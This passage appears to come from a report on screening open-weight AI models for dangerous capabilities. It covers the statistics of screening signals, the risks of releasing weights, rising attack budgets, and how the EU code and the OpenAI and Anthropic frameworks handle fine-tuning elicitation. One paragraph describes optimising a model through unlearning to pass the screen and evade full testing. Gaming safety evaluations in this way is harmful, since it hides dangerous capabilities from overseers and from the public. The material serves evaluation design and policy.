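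A cleared model still has a 1 in 73 (1.4%) chance of being dangerous. If a full test costs $1 million and would reliably find and prevent the problem, testing one more cleared model pays for itself when the harm avoided is worth more than $73 million. The harm from a capability that might contribute to a pandemic could easily exceed that. Screening therefore makes most sense when there are many models and too few resources to test them all. A developer about to release one very capable model has a much weaker case for skipping the test.

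The 1.4% also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 50 of the 100 models would cross the threshold, the same signal would clear 45 models, five of them dangerous, so the risk for each cleared model would be 11%. As open models become more capable, an evaluator who keeps using the same signal would clear increasingly risky models, even if the signal stayed equally accurate.

The 90% catch rate is hard to establish. If a validation study contained ten dangerous models and the signal caught nine, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Showing with 95% confidence that a signal catches at least 95% of dangerous models would require testing it on 59 of them with no misses, assuming the models are independent. Nobody has attacked that many dangerous models, and models from the same family are not independent.

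Developers could also learn to pass the screen. If models can skip the full test by having a low probe score or a high domain loss, a developer can use unlearning to produce either one, so a model the screen misses may be one that was optimised to look safe. An evaluator can make this harder by keeping some signals private and fully testing a random sample of the cleared models. The random sample would also show whether the catch rate has fallen.

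### Why a missed open-weight model is different

When a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. Once it has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies if the ability was missed, whereas a false alarm only leads to one unnecessary test. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for running a full test, even if many harmless models are then tested. A developer can also offer the model through a monitored service first and publish the weights once testing is finished.

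Attacks also become easier after release. If the cost of a given attack halves every year, one that costs $1 million on release day would cost $125,000 three years later, and far more people could afford it. Attackers also get better recipes, tools and training data, some of it written by newer models. A small example is Khatri and colleagues' change in numerical precision, which raised the level a model could reach without changing the original weights. The fine-tuned ceiling C(M, b) stays the same for a fixed b, but the b available to attackers keeps growing, and people discover better attacks within it.

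A forecast made at release should therefore use the budget that attackers are likely to have later. How far ahead to look is a matter of judgement. An old model adds little risk once much stronger open models are available, so the relevant period may be a few years at most. This reasoning does not hold if the stronger models have better safeguards or were trained on less hazardous data.

### What developers and regulators require

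The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. When signatories evaluate a model, they must try to bring out its full capabilities, at a level that matches what the relevant misusers could do. The code lists fine-tuning among the methods for doing this. Signatories must also ensure that their safeguards can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model.

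The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A forecaster could supply evidence on all three, but the code doesn't specify the margin's size or a formula for calculating it.

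The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a two-step process that resembles screening. Automated tests serve as proxies for a dangerous capability, and a result above a preset level can lead to a deeper investigation with experts. The automated tests are meant to approximate everything the assumed adversary could extract, and they use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so they test a modified model rather than forecast from the released one. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required at least basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals and improve tool use. To supplement testing, it also called for informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation might improve the results before the next round of tests.

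Neither these documents nor Tse and colleagues' framework explicitly allows a forecast from low-compute measurements to replace a fine-tuning test. The EU code comes closest, because it lets a signatory skip independent external evaluation of a model that the signatory shows to be at least as safe as an existing reference model. Part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks. For open-weight models, this comparison would be unreliable if one of the two had been through unlearning.

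Developers already make such inferences informally, as OpenAI did when it applied its gpt-oss results to gpt-oss-safeguard. That forecast relied on a full test of a very closely related model, and this kind of shortcut is so far much better supported than a forecast from signals alone.
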